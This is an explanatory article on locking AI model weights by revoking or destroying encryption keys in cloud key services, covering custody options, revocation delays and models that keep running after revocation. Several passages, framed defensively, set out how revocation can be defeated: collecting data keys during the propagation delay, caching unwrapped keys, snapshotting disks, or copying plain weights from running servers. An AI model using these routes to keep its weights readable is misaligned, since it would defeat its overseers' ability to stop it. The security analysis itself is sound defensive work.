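# Locking AI Model Weights by Revoking or Destroying Encryption Keys

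## What does it mean to lock model weights with a key?

A stored AI model is a set of very large files of numbers. The model's owner can encrypt those files, which scrambles them so that only someone with a short secret, the key, can unscramble them. The owner can then lock the files temporarily by withdrawing the key, or permanently by destroying every copy of it. The files stay on the disks in either case. The large cloud providers built the tools for this to protect business data of every kind. Applied to AI, the same tools might disable a stolen or dangerous model without anyone first having to find its files.

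### Weights and checkpoints

Most current AI models are neural networks. A program multiplies the input by stored numbers, called weights, adds up the results and passes them to the next of many stages. Training adjusts the weights repeatedly until the outputs are good, so the trained weights hold what the model has learned. The program is tiny compared with the weights. Someone with suitable hardware can run the model if they have the weights, but not if they have only the program.

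During training, the developer periodically saves the weights to disk, partly to avoid losing work in a crash. Each saved set is called a checkpoint, as is the finished version that a company puts into service. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on protecting weights while a model serves customers, notes that a checkpoint in service is long-lived and stays the same across millions of requests, which makes it a fixed target for attackers.

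The weights are also valuable. *CloakLM* points out that they hold everything the developer paid for in training, in a compact form that a competitor could run or train further for almost nothing. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, warns that a thief could also remove the limits on what a model will do, since these are often in the weights themselves, and distribute the unrestricted version. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reported no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. That is little reassurance, because the report also cites research indicating that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers.

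Encrypting the weights is standard advice. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* recommends it for files both in storage and in transit. *Deploying AI Systems Securely* adds that the keys should be stored in a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that uses keys without releasing them.

### What encryption does to a checkpoint

A model with one trillion weights, each taking up two bytes, has a checkpoint of 2 trillion bytes, or 2 terabytes (TB). The usual way to encrypt such a file is the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) with a 256-bit key, which is a string of 256 random ones and zeros. The key is 32 bytes long, so the file is 62.5 billion times as long as its key. A sample key of this length in the documentation for AWS, Amazon's cloud business, is written as 44 text characters.

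A thief could not feasibly guess the key. There are about 10^77 possible keys of this length, and a machine that tried a billion billion of them every second would need more than 10^51 years to try them all. A thief also could not run the model without decrypting the file, because the GPUs (the chips that do a model's arithmetic) would receive 2 TB of random-looking numbers with no usable relation to the weights.

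This is why the encrypted file can be stored in fairly exposed places. *Protecting CPU AI On Edge TEEs* (2026), which deals with models on devices outside the developer's premises, assumes that an attacker can obtain the encrypted model, so the defence depends entirely on keeping the key out of reach. The paper also gives a reason to use encryption that detects tampering. Without that check, an attacker might flip bits in the encrypted file, watch how the model's outputs change and work out the weights. Encryption cannot stop someone who can write to the disk from ruining the checkpoint, even if they cannot read the weights.

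### Envelope encryption, step by step

Cloud providers use two keys to encrypt files as large as model weights. A data key encrypts the files. A root key encrypts only the data key and stays inside a key management service (KMS), the cloud service that holds keys and uses them on request. Encrypting one key with another is known as wrapping, and the whole arrangement is called envelope encryption. Having the KMS encrypt the files directly would be impractical because it is built for small inputs. Google's accepts at most 64 kibibytes at a time, according to Google Cloud's *Envelope encryption*, so a 2 TB checkpoint would take some 30 million separate requests.

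1. The operator's software obtains a data key, 32 fresh random bytes. Google Cloud advises customers to generate it on their own machine. On Amazon's service the software can ask the key service for one and, as AWS's *Generate data keys* explains, gets back two versions: a plain one to use at once and a wrapped one to store.
2. The software encrypts the checkpoint with the plain data key. This happens on the operator's own server, and the key service never sees the weights.
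3. The key service wraps the data key under the root key. (On Amazon's service this has already happened in step 1.)
4. The software stores the wrapped data key beside the encrypted files and erases the plain data key from memory.
5. When a server needs to load the model, it fetches the files and the wrapped data key, and sends the wrapped data key to the key service. If the root key is usable and the server has permission, the service unwraps the data key and sends it back. The server decrypts the files, loads the weights and erases the data key again.

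Let W be the weights, D the data key and R the root key. The operator stores C = Encrypt(D, W) and K = Encrypt(R, D). To load the model, the key service computes D = Decrypt(R, K), and the server then computes W = Decrypt(D, C). A thief who copies the entire storage system gets C and K but can't decrypt either without R, and AWS states that its root keys never leave its HSMs unencrypted.

The lock takes effect at step 5, because every fresh load from the encrypted files requires the root key. This step is also the weak point, because the plain data key exists briefly on an ordinary server. A person or program that copies it there can decrypt those files from then on without using the key service. The instruction to erase the key promptly does not ensure that this happens. AWS says its service does not store, manage or track data keys, so the customer has to keep track of any copies.

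One root key can wrap any number of data keys. A large checkpoint usually consists of many files, and Google Cloud recommends a new data key for each write, so a developer with dozens of checkpoints may have thousands of data keys under a single root key. Disabling that root key blocks all of them. But because a data key is so small, an operator can also wrap it under a second root key with little computation, which AWS lists as a benefit of the method. Either root key can then unlock the same 2 TB file, so disabling one doesn't block access while the other still works.

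### An example deployment

Suppose a company runs the one-trillion-weight model in a commercial cloud. It keeps the master copy of the checkpoint in object storage, a service that stores whole files and delivers them over the network. It keeps further copies on network disks, which a server uses like its own disks but which are physically elsewhere. Each of the company's 100 servers also keeps a complete copy on its internal drives, so that it can restart without downloading 2 TB again. These local copies total 200 TB. The weights are also in GPU memory while the model is running. The number of servers that one running copy occupies depends on how much memory their GPUs have.

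| Where the weights are | In what form | What it takes to read them |
|---|---|---|
| Object storage | Encrypted files, with the wrapped data key beside them | The data key, which only the root key can unwrap |
| Network disks | Encrypted disks, each with a data key of its own | The disk's data key, wrapped under the same root key |
| Local drives of 100 servers | Files that the servers have already decrypted, on drives that the provider encrypts with its own keys | Access to the running server |
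| GPU memory | Plain numbers in use | Access to the running server |

The company's root key controls decryption in the first two rows. For network disks, this is the providers' normal design. Google Cloud's *Protect resources with Cloud KMS keys* explains that the customer's key wraps the keys that encrypt the disk, but that customers can't use their own keys for local solid-state drives, where Google's infrastructure manages the keys. The arrangement in the third row is therefore partly a limit set by the provider and partly a convenience. A stricter company could copy the files to the local drives still encrypted and decrypt them only as they load into GPU memory. Each restart would then need the root key and be somewhat slower, and a fault in the key service could stop the servers from loading the model.

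In the fourth row, the weights are already unlocked, so a running model keeps running after the root key is revoked or destroyed. AWS's *How unusable KMS keys affect data keys* describes the same behavior for disks, where a data key already in use keeps working.

The 32-byte key controls only those copies of the 2 TB of weights that are still encrypted under it. These include encrypted copies the company has forgotten about and encrypted copies a thief has taken.

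### Why destroy a key and leave the files

The idea of erasing data by destroying its encryption key predates cloud computing and began with backup tapes. *A Revocable Backup System* (Boneh and Lipton, 1996) addressed the problem that deleting a file from a computer usually leaves copies of it on tape. To remove those, an operator had to fetch and mount each tape and erase the file, and could easily miss one. The system instead encrypted each chosen file with a random key before writing it to tape. To delete the file from every tape at once, without anyone handling the tapes, the system "forgot" the key. Boneh and Lipton remarked that using cryptography to erase information, rather than to protect it, was new.

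Boneh and Lipton's system kept all the file keys in one key-file, which also had to be backed up, because losing it in a disk crash would make every tape useless. But an unencrypted copy on tape would preserve the keys that users wanted to destroy. The system therefore encrypted the key-file under a master key, which was replaced at each backup and never written to tape in readable form. In the simplest version, the operator wrote the current master key on paper or saved it to a floppy disk, and destroyed the previous one. A deletion became final only at the next backup, when the operator destroyed the old master key. This structure resembles envelope encryption, with the file keys as the data keys and the master key as the root key.

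Within months, Tim May (1996) objected on the cypherpunks mailing list, in *"Forward Privacy" for ISPs and Customers*, that keys are data too, so the scheme "just transfers the problem from one set of data to another". He was ready to bet that many internet providers would keep backups of the disk with the keys on it. May was right in principle, and the danger he described remains, but the scheme makes the problem smaller. In the example deployment, the operator has to account for every copy of a 32-byte key that ideally has never left one kind of device, instead of finding every copy of a 2 TB file across storage services, disks and a hundred servers.

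Perlman (2005), in *The Ephemerizer*, argued that a key is somewhat easier to manage than the data it encrypts because it is smaller. Someone must still keep the key reliably available for as long as the data matters and then reliably destroy it. These duties conflict because spare copies guard against loss but make the key harder to destroy. Perlman proposed a specialised server, the ephemerizer, which would create keys, help with decryption and destroy each key at a set time. In a follow-up paper, *File System Design with Assured Delete*, she argued that such a server should not back up its keys, and that using several independent servers would protect against loss instead.

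That second paper contains the early case most like a stolen model. A spy ship carries encrypted data, and the key is on land. If an enemy captures the ship, the owner can tell the server to stop serving anyone captured with it, without destroying the key. The data on board is then useless to the enemy, but the owner can still read copies at home. Perlman also acknowledged that nothing in her system stopped a user from saving the decrypted data somewhere else. The local drives in the example deployment are one such place.

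### Disabling a key, scheduling its deletion, destroying it

People often confuse suspending a key with destroying it, and the spy ship example shows the difference. Cloud key services also offer an intermediate step, scheduling the key for deletion.

When a root key is disabled, the key service keeps it but refuses every request to use it until someone with the right permission enables it again. AWS's *Enable and disable keys* describes disabling as a temporary, easily undone step and the safe alternative to deletion. Disabling is one form of revocation, which also includes other reversible ways of making a root key unusable, such as removing a server's permission to use it.

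Scheduling a key for deletion starts a waiting period. During that period the key still exists, but the service will not unwrap anything with it, just as if it were disabled, and someone with permission can cancel the deletion. Google Cloud's *Key version states* specifies that a key restored this way comes back disabled, so someone must also enable it before any file can be opened.

When the waiting period ends, the service destroys the key by deleting it. AWS warns that data encrypted under a deleted key is then unrecoverable, with a few exceptions for special kinds of key. Destroying every copy of a key to make data unreadable is called crypto-shredding. *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025), the current guidance from the US standards institute NIST, calls it cryptographic erase. Deleting a key counts as crypto-shredding only if no other copy of the key and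 no readable copy of the weights survives.

These situations have the same practical effect on a server that tries to load the checkpoint, because the data key stays wrapped in each. If nobody takes further action, a disabled key stays disabled and the checkpoint remains recoverable for years, but a key scheduled for deletion will be destroyed.

The names on the controls can be misleading. Google Cloud's *Destroy and restore key versions* shows that the button in the web console is labeled "Destroy", and only the confirmation prompt says "Schedule Destruction". An executive who orders the key destroyed this way in an emergency and announces that the weights are gone would be wrong, because anyone with permission to restore the key could still recover them.

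An operator can also easily lock too little or too much. A root key in Google's service can have several versions, because customers replace the key material from time to time, and older versions can still decrypt while they are enabled. An operator who disables only the newest version would leave checkpoints wrapped under earlier versions readable. An operator might also destroy a key that protects more than anyone remembered. AWS does not record how many files depend on a root key, so customers have to work this out from evidence of the key's past use.

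## Who can hold the key, and who can withdraw it?

Who has permission to disable a root key depends on where the key is kept and whose account controls it. The company in the example could leave its key entirely to the cloud provider, keep it on its own premises, or choose one of several arrangements in between. The choice matters most when the company and the provider disagree. Either may want the weights locked while the other wants them usable, or may want to read them after the other has locked them.

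The table runs from the arrangement closest to the provider to the one furthest away.

| Form of custody | Who can disable the key | Who can destroy it | What the provider can do against the customer's will | What the customer can do against the provider's will |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider-owned key | Provider | Provider | Lock the files or permit their decryption | Delete or move the files, but not lock them |
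| Customer-managed key | Customer | Customer, after a waiting period | Refuse to serve the key, but not extract it | Lock the files |
| Imported key | Customer | Customer, who can remove the provider's copy at once but must also destroy its own | Refuse to serve the key, but not extract it | Lock the files |
| Dedicated HSM in the provider's data centre | Customer | Customer | Cut off the HSM, but not extract the key | Lock the files |
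| External key | Customer, on either side of the connection | Customer, on either side | Refuse to do its part, but not unwrap a data key alone | Lock the files without using the provider's controls |
| Customer's own key, used before upload | Customer | Customer | Delete or withhold the files, but not read them | Lock the files without involving the provider |

### Keys in the provider's own service

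A company that stores its checkpoint in the cloud with default settings usually gets encryption, but not control of the key. AWS encrypts such data with keys that belong to the storage service. Customers pay nothing for these keys and cannot see them, check who has used them, change their permissions or delete them. Each service uses its keys for many customers, so AWS might not be able to lock one company's weights by disabling a key without also locking other customers' data.

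Some older AWS services use keys that appear in the customer's account under names beginning "aws/". The customer can read these keys' permissions and see a log of their use, but cannot change anything about them. AWS describes them as permanently enabled. A customer that plans to rely on revocation should find out which type of key it has before an emergency, since it may be unable to disable a key listed in its own account.

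With a customer-managed key, the company alone controls who may use the key, because AWS treats the account that creates it as its sole owner. AWS also states that nobody, including its own operators, can view or export the plain key. These are AWS's claims about its own system, but it also describes some checks on that system. Changes to the HSMs' internal software need approval from more than one person, and AWS says that a separate group within Amazon and a NIST-certified laboratory review that process.

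The company has exclusive control over the permissions on a customer-managed key, so it can disable the key even if AWS objects. But AWS runs the machines that enforce those permissions. If AWS stopped answering requests, the company could not move its root key elsewhere.

A company legally owns the key, but in practice whoever can act through the company's account controls it. That includes an intruder with an administrator's password or an AI agent with overly broad permissions. As a precaution, the company can keep the root key in a separate account that only the security team can enter. AWS lets one account grant another the use of a key, so the servers can have permission to decrypt with the key but not manage it. A server administrator then cannot re-enable the key after it has been disabled.

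An imported key is a root key that the customer generates on its own equipment and sends to the provider's HSMs, encrypted so that only those HSMs can decrypt it. The customer keeps a copy and can remove the provider's copy immediately, whereas AWS waits 7 to 30 days before deleting a key it generated itself. Removing the provider's copy does not destroy the key, because the customer can import its own copy again.

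The customer can also set an expiry date when it imports a key, after which AWS automatically deletes its copy. An ordinary key keeps the weights readable until someone disables it, but a key that expires every day makes them unreadable unless someone renews it. That would help if the people who should order a revocation were unreachable. AWS points out that customers can automate the renewal to avoid outages, but the weights then stay readable until someone stops the renewal program, much as with an ordinary key.

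For virtual machine disks, Google also let customers supply the key with each request instead of leaving it in Google's key service, but it is withdrawing this option. According to Google Cloud's *Deprecation of customer-supplied encryption keys (CSEK) in Compute Engine*, customers have been unable to encrypt disks, images or snapshots this way since 20 July 2026, and the feature will disappear completely on 20 July 2027. Google recommends customer-managed keys in its key service instead.

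### HSMs reserved for one customer

A provider's ordinary key service uses a shared fleet of HSMs. A customer who wants more separation can rent its own HSMs, which AWS sells as CloudHSM. AWS's key service can then use the customer's cluster, which must have at least two HSMs, to wrap and unwrap data keys. The customer controls the cluster through a login system independent of AWS. AWS says one reason to choose this setup is that the customer can remove a key immediately and prove the removal by independent means. The customer also takes on the risk of making the weights unreadable by misconfiguring the cluster or accidentally deleting a key.

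Microsoft's Azure cloud has a similar service called Managed HSM. According to Microsoft's *External key management for Azure Managed HSM is now in public preview* (2026), only the customer controls this hardware and Microsoft has no access to the keys. The customer generates recovery secrets and keeps them offline, and Microsoft says it cannot decrypt the keys or rebuild the cluster without those secrets. Permission to use the keys is separate from the customer's general Azure permissions, so someone who takes over an ordinary administrator's account does not automatically get to use the keys.

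Microsoft also rents out HSMs that do not connect to the encryption built into Azure's storage services, so a company using them would need its own software to encrypt the checkpoint. One of these products, Dedicated HSM, gave customers full administrative control, but Microsoft stopped accepting new customers for it in August 2025 and will end support on 31 July 2028.

All of this hardware is in the provider's buildings, so the provider can disconnect the device that contains the key even if it cannot read the key.

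### How AWS External Key Store works

With an external key, that device is outside the provider's control. In AWS's version, External Key Store, the customer supplies an external key manager, usually an HSM, which holds and uses the key, and a proxy program, which relays requests between AWS and the key manager. Both can be on the customer's premises, in another company's data centre or in another cloud.

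AWS's *External key stores* sets out what happens when someone stores a new file:

1. The storage service asks AWS's key service for a data key.
2. The key service generates the data key and encrypts it with a key that stays inside AWS's HSMs.
3. The key service signs a request and sends it to the proxy with the encrypted data key and the name of the external key. The plain data key does not leave AWS.
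4. The proxy checks the signature, applies any rules the customer has set, and passes the request on.
5. The key manager encrypts the data key a second time, with the external key, and returns the result by the same route.
6. The storage service receives the plain data key and the doubly wrapped copy, and uses them as in ordinary envelope encryption.

Let D be the data key, A the key inside AWS and E the external key. The wrapped copy of D is K = Encrypt(E, Encrypt(A, D)). To read the file, AWS needs the key manager, which always keeps E outside the cloud, to remove the outer layer of encryption. AWS then removes the inner layer, so D = Decrypt(A, Decrypt(E, K)). The weights stay in the cloud throughout.

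The order of the two layers protects both sides. A burglar who stole the key manager would get E, but everything that had passed through it would still be encrypted under A. AWS has A and all the files, but it cannot remove the outer layer.

It also means that either side can stop decryption, but neither can decrypt alone. AWS's *KMS keys in external key stores* explains that the two keys are enabled and disabled separately, and that decryption fails if either one is disabled. If AWS withdrew its service, the company could not read the files elsewhere, even if it still had E.

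AWS warns that a customer who deletes an AWS-side key cannot recreate it by setting up a new one with the same external key, because each AWS-side key has its own key material. An intruder with enough rights in the company's AWS account could therefore make the weights permanently unreadable without touching the external key. Keeping a key outside the provider does little to prevent unwanted destruction, although it protects well against unwanted reading.

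### What disconnecting does

The company can order AWS to disconnect the whole key store, which makes every key in it unusable. This takes about five minutes, according to AWS's *Disconnect an external key store*. Disabling keys is quicker, but the company has to do it one key at a time. The store can stay disconnected indefinitely, as AWS's *Connect and disconnect external key stores* notes, and the company can reconnect it at any time.

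Both of those orders go through AWS, so anyone with sufficient rights in the company's AWS account can reverse them. The company can also switch off the proxy or disable the external key in the key manager on its own side. In its post announcing the service, AWS calls the proxy "effectively a kill switch you control". Someone who had taken over the AWS account could not switch the proxy back on from there. This is the main advantage of an external key over a customer-managed one for a company that no longer trusts its own cloud account.

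The proxy can also refuse selectively, because AWS tells it which user or program made each request and which key and operation the request involves. The company could cut off one suspect system while its other servers continued to load the model, or allow decryption only for a short list of machines.

None of these actions affects data keys already unwrapped or weights already loaded.

### What an external key costs in availability

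An external key adds equipment that has to respond quickly every time a server unwraps a data key. AWS's *Monitor external key stores* specifies that the proxy should answer within 250 milliseconds. The key service tries once more after a network timeout, then reports the key as unavailable. AWS advises placing the equipment close enough to the data centre for a round trip of 35 milliseconds or less. It also recommends a key manager that can handle 1,800 requests a second.

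These limits matter less for model weights than for most business data, because a checkpoint consists of relatively few, very large files. Suppose the company has split its 2 TB checkpoint into 1,000 files, each with its own data key. If all 100 servers loaded the model from object storage at once, they would send 100,000 requests to the key manager. Each server would need at least 160 seconds to receive 2 TB over a 100-gigabit-per-second connection, so the requests would average at most about 625 a second. A busy database with millions of small records could generate far more.

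Outages are harder to avoid. If the proxy, the key manager and the connection between them each worked 99.9% of the time and failed at different times, decryption would be unavailable for about 26 hours a year. An outage also occurs if the security certificate that identifies the proxy expires. AWS then can't communicate with the proxy, and everything encrypted under the external keys is inaccessible until someone renews the certificate. If the company loses the external key, it permanently loses access to everything encrypted under that key.

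When a customer keeps the key outside AWS, a failure on the customer's side can stop servers with encrypted disks from starting and storage services from delivering files. In AWS's announcement of the service, one of its product managers compared the arrangement to "running your own tunnel to oxygen through a very fragile path". AWS does not compensate customers for such outages. It excludes external keys from the uptime guarantee for its key service and from the guarantees of any other service in which the customer uses them.

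AWS recommends external keys only where a regulation or similar obligation requires them, because it expects the added risk to availability and latency to outweigh the perceived security benefit for most customers. As an alternative, it suggests imported keys with a very short expiry, which may give similar control. AWS has a commercial interest in keeping keys inside its own service, but its engineering reasons are sound. According to the announcement, some customers without a legal obligation asked for external keys, and all of them eventually settled for keys in the cloud.

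That advice assumes that the customer's main fear is losing access to its data. For a company that wants to be able to stop a dangerous model, it is useful that the weights become unreadable whenever the outside equipment doesn't respond. But engineers who don't want a failed proxy to take down the service have a strong reason to keep decrypted copies on the servers' local drives, as the example deployment already does, and those copies can defeat the lock.

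### Google's and Microsoft's versions

Google's Cloud External Key Manager works in much the same way. The root key stays in an outside key manager, and Google's key service sends requests to it. The outside equipment can become a bottleneck there too. Thales' *Google EKM Performance Summary* reports a load test by Thales, which sells such key managers. Response time grew almost sevenfold as the load rose 28%, from about 810 to 1,040 operations a second. Equipment sized for an ordinary day could therefore fail when many servers restart together, which is likely after an incident. The customer can spread the load over several machines that share the same keys, but it then has more copies to account for if it ever wants to destroy a key.

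Microsoft announced external keys for Azure Managed HSM later, on 7 July 2026, as a preview that customers can use only after their Microsoft account team enables it. The Swiss HSM manufacturer Securosys supports the service, and its documentation, *Azure Managed HSM External Key Management*, describes a request path much like AWS's. An Azure service calls Managed HSM, which calls the proxy, which calls the customer's HSM. The proxy also has 250 milliseconds to answer. It can relay only encryption and decryption requests, so Azure cannot use it to create or delete a key.

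Securosys (2026) says customers remain in control "under any circumstance" because they can revoke keys at any time. Microsoft agrees that customers can disconnect their hardware at any time, which stops all operations with the key. But it discourages external keys as strongly as AWS does, advising customers to adopt them "only when required" by regulation or contract and not to expect better basic security from them. Microsoft's uptime guarantee ends at the point where Managed HSM calls the customer's proxy.

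Securosys lets customers run the proxy inside Azure, which is convenient and keeps response times short but undoes some of the separation. Microsoft would still be unable to read the key, but the proxy the company would use to cut access would be running on Microsoft's machines. The company would have to use the controls on the HSM itself to be sure of cutting access.

### Encryption before upload

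An external key does not hide the weights from the provider. Each time the storage service opens a file, the provider's machines hold the plain data key and the decrypted contents. *AWS KMS XKS SoftHSM* (jeremylem, 2026), a personal blog post about building an external key system, points out that AWS could copy the plain data before encrypting it, or keep data keys that it should have erased. Customers who regard the provider as a threat should encrypt their files before uploading them, or stay out of the cloud.

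If a checkpoint only needs to be stored, the company can encrypt it before upload and be the only one holding the key. The company can then withdraw the key by refusing to use it, or destroy it, without anyone's permission. The provider receives only encrypted files and can't decrypt them, though it can delete them or refuse to return them.

Encrypting weights before upload works well for old checkpoints and backups. But to run a model on GPUs rented from the provider, the company must decrypt the weights on machines the provider controls. Without special hardware to reduce that exposure, any copy that runs in the cloud loses the main benefit of encrypting before upload.

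### If the customer refuses to revoke

Suppose the provider is convinced that the company's model is causing serious harm, and the company will not disable its key. With a provider-owned key, the provider can disable it directly. With a customer-managed key, AWS's published design gives only the customer permissions over the key, but AWS could stop its key service from answering the company's requests. With an external key, AWS could likewise refuse to remove the inner layer of encryption.

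The provider can stop a customer's model more directly by shutting down the customer's servers. Unlike revoking a key, this also stops models that are already running. Whether the provider may do this depends on its contract with the customer and the law.

Neither measure locks copies that the company keeps elsewhere unencrypted or encrypted with its own keys. Refusing to serve the root key does lock encrypted copies stored elsewhere if their data keys exist only in wrapped form, because only AWS's HSMs can unwrap those keys. A company that expected a dispute could avoid this by saving the unencrypted data keys while it still had access.

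### What a government order can reach

A government may order the provider to hand over the weights or to make them unusable. An external key mainly obstructs the first kind of order. Fortanix, which sells external key managers, advertises that customers can use them to block access that US authorities might demand from AWS under the CLOUD Act. This 2018 law covers data that American providers control, even when it is stored abroad. The technical part of Fortanix's claim is sound for files at rest, because AWS can surrender only encrypted files if the customer refuses to unwrap the data keys.

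The protection is weaker for a model in use. If AWS had kept any data keys, contrary to its stated practice, a government could compel it to produce them, as jeremylem observes. The provider also has physical possession of the running servers, which contain the unencrypted weights. An external key would not physically prevent the provider from copying those weights or starting to save data keys. Whether a court could require it to do either is a legal question that a vendor's page and a personal blog can't settle.

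An order to lock the weights is much easier to carry out, since AWS can block decryption by refusing to do its half of it. A government that wants the weights destroyed or made unreadable everywhere would still need to deal with the company, which may have other copies, and with whoever runs the key manager. The key manager may be in another country.

Someone other than the company can run the key manager. Microsoft allows a trusted third party to run it, and AWS lets customers put it anywhere outside AWS. In principle, an auditor or a public authority could hold the external key and lock a company's weights even if both the company and the cloud provider objected. Under AWS's double encryption, this party would never see the weights or even an unencrypted data key, so holding the external key would not let it steal the model.

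This arrangement is weak because the company must be able to load its model routinely, and each time it does, its servers receive unencrypted data keys that they could keep. AWS's ReEncrypt operation can also move a wrapped data key from one root key to another. The outside party could set its proxy to reject ReEncrypt requests, but it could not detect a saved copy of an unencrypted key. It could therefore reliably block access only to checkpoints whose data keys it had never agreed to unwrap.

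## How quickly does revocation take effect, and what keeps running?

After the company in the example disables its root key, the key service usually stops unwrapping data keys within a minute, but the model may keep answering requests for months. Three delays account for the difference. The change has to reach every machine in the key service, servers and storage services may keep data keys they unwrapped earlier, and a model already in GPU memory runs until its program or server stops.

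### When the key service starts to refuse

A cloud key service runs on many machines, and an order to disable a key reaches some of them before others. For a short time, one machine may reject a request that another would still grant. Engineers call such a system eventually consistent.

AWS's *Amazon KMS eventual consistency* gives a typical delay of less than a few seconds, but several minutes in some cases. According to Google Cloud's *Cloud KMS resource consistency*, a disabled key version typically remains usable for up to one minute, and in exceptional cases for several hours. Google reports these exceptional cases on its service health page, where operators can check whether one is under way.

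Google also lets an operator remove a server's permission to use the key. That takes effect within seconds, and Google recommends it to customers who can't wait for the disabled state to spread. But it blocks only the users and programs whose permission the operator removes, so an old backup program the operator forgets can keep unwrapping data keys until the disabling takes effect. An operator in a hurry should therefore both remove permissions and disable the key. Re-enabling a key version takes effect instantly at Google, so reversing a revocation can be faster than carrying it out.

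A program that is ready to act can exploit a delay of seconds. Suppose again that the company has split its checkpoint into 1,000 files, each with its own data key. A program that sent 100 requests a second would collect all the data keys in 10 seconds. Together the keys take up only 32,000 bytes, so the program could save them anywhere and use them to decrypt the files later, as long as it could still download them from storage. When it revokes the key, the company should therefore also cut off access to the files. But an intruder with that much access could have collected the data keys the day before, so shortening the delay further would add little protection.

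Some revocations take longer because the customer has to repeat them or another company has to act. Atlassian, which sells workplace software, lets customers supply their own AWS keys in two regions. According to Atlassian's *Learn about security solutions and standards*, the customer must disable the keys in both regions, and Atlassian may take up to an hour to start revoking access. A developer that keeps checkpoints in several regions under separate root keys would also have to disable the key in each one, and missing a region would leave a readable copy.

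### Data keys that outlast the revocation

AWS uses the example of a network disk and a virtual machine to show how a data key can outlast the revocation. A virtual machine is a rented share of a physical server that behaves like a separate computer.

1. The customer creates an encrypted disk. The disk service obtains a data key from the key service and stores the wrapped copy with the disk.
2. The customer attaches the disk to a virtual machine. AWS uses the root key to unwrap the data key and loads the plain data key into its Nitro hardware, which encrypts everything the machine writes to the disk and decrypts everything it reads.
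3. The customer disables the root key. Nothing changes for the virtual machine, because the Nitro hardware uses the data key and has no further need of the root key.
4. The customer detaches the disk, and AWS removes the data key from the Nitro hardware.
5. Someone tries to attach the disk again. The attempt fails because the key service will not unwrap the data key.

AWS sets no limit on the time between steps 3 and 4. In the example deployment, a network disk attached in January would still be readable in June if nobody detached it. The server could read all 2 TB from it, reload the model after the program crashed, or copy the files somewhere that the root key does not protect. Keeping the data key in separate hardware makes it hard to steal, but anyone who controls the server does not need the key, because the Nitro hardware decrypts whatever the server reads.

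Disabling the root key locks an attached disk only once the disk is detached. The company could disable the key and then immediately tell AWS to detach every affected disk. If it detached the disks first, someone could reattach them before the key was disabled.

Google Cloud also lets customers move a disk to a different root key without interrupting the machine using it, by wrapping the same data key under the new root key. It also explains how to take a disk's contents out of the customer's control, by making a snapshot (a copy of the disk at one moment) and creating a new disk from it under Google's own keys. Revoking the original root key would not affect the new disk. Google does not allow new snapshots of a disk after its key has been revoked, but an insider could have made one beforehand.

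In object storage, a server normally needs a key unwrapped for each file it reads, rather than once when a disk is attached, so revocation should block the next read. Amazon's object storage service, S3, has an option called Bucket Keys that can weaken this protection. With it on, S3 keeps an intermediate key for a whole container of files instead of calling the key service for each file. Securosys' *Encrypting AWS S3 Bucket* warns that S3 then keeps cached data keys "for a brief duration", even after the customer has switched off its external key proxy, but does not specify how long. Bucket Keys save the most for customers who store millions of small files. A company with 1,000 very large files could leave the option off at little cost and avoid the uncertainty.

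The company's own software can introduce the same delay. The AWS Encryption SDK, a code library for encrypting files before they go into storage, has an optional cache that keeps unencrypted data keys in memory for reuse. The programmer sets a maximum age for these keys. If it is one hour, a program that unwrapped a data key just before the revocation can use it for another hour. The cache holds only data keys that the program has already unwrapped, so a program that had opened 10 of the 1,000 files could not open the other 990. An intruder who had altered the program could bypass the time limit and keep the cached keys indefinitely.

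Other services check the key's status on a schedule. ServiceNow, a business software company, lets customers encrypt fields in their records under a key in AWS. ServiceNow's *Change the status of an AWS KMS Key* describes a background job that updates the status every 30 minutes. If customers disabled their keys at random moments, the job would register the change 15 minutes later on average. AWS would already be refusing new requests by then, so the delay matters most for anything ServiceNow can still do without asking AWS. The same delay applies to restoring service.

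Providers can also build a service that stops by itself when it loses its key. *TDE High availability with customer-managed key for Azure SQL Databases* (Janini, 2022) describes a Microsoft database service that does this. Within 10 minutes of losing access to its key, a database starts to deny all connections, including those of users who could previously read it. AWS's attached disk stays readable indefinitely in the same situation because it is designed differently. The drawback of the stricter design is that a fault that cuts off the key for 10 minutes will also take the database out of service.

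### Why a loaded model needs no key

Once a server has loaded the weights into GPU memory, the GPUs read them directly each time they produce a piece of text. No step in that calculation uses the data key or the root key, so the model would give the same answers even if the server lost its connection to the key service.

A running model eventually stops when a server fails or an engineer installs an update, but waiting for that would take too long in an emergency. Suppose each server needs to restart once every 100 days on average, at random times, and every restart requires the root key. The share of servers still running t days after revocation would then be e^(−t/100). Half would still be running after 69 days, and 5% after 300 days. A large model spread over several servers would stop sooner. If each copy ran on four servers and stopped when any one of them stopped, half of the copies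 would be gone after 17 days.

Those figures apply to the stricter company described earlier, which decrypts its files only as they load into GPU memory. In the example deployment, a crashed model program can reload the weights from the decrypted copy on its server's local drives, so such crashes would not reduce the number of running copies.

A running server can also send new, unencrypted copies of the weights to other machines. At the full speed of a 100-gigabit connection, each copy would take 160 seconds.

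### Local drives

A customer's root key can cover Google's network disks but not its local solid-state drives, so revoking the key has no effect on a local drive. The customer can instead lock a local drive by terminating its virtual machine, because Google Cloud then deletes the drive's own keys, which makes the contents unreadable. If the example deployment were on Google's cloud, the company could lock all 200 TB of local copies by terminating the 100 servers, without overwriting any drives.

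Azure similarly encrypts its local drives, which it calls temporary disks, with Microsoft's own keys, even if the customer's key protects the other disks. Virtual machines of version 5 and above encrypt their temporary disks automatically, while older types do so only if the customer turns on encryption at host. With that feature on, the server's local cache of a network disk uses the same kind of key as the disk, so the customer's key covers the cache if it covers the disk.

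### Automatic shutdown on Azure and Google Cloud

Azure and Google Cloud can both shut down a virtual machine after the customer revokes a key, which also stops any model loaded in the machine's memory. They differ in how much the customer has to set up in advance.

If a customer disables or deletes a key, or the key expires, Azure automatically shuts down every virtual machine with an operating system or data disk that uses the key. Microsoft says reads and writes generally start to fail one hour after the change, but it gives no separate time for the shutdown. A model in GPU memory might keep running for a while after the disks fail if its program doesn't need to read or write anything, so one hour is a reasonable figure for planning but not a guaranteed limit.

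After a customer revokes a key, Google Cloud shuts down a running machine within 7 hours, but only if the customer had already chosen the shutdown option for that machine. Otherwise the machine keeps running. Revocation still prevents anyone from starting a machine if any of its attached disks has a revoked key, attaching such a disk to another machine, or creating a new disk from an encrypted snapshot. Google instructs customers to select the shutdown option when they create a machine, or to include it in a template that applies to many machines. A company with 100 servers should therefore set up the option long before it has a reason to revoke a key.

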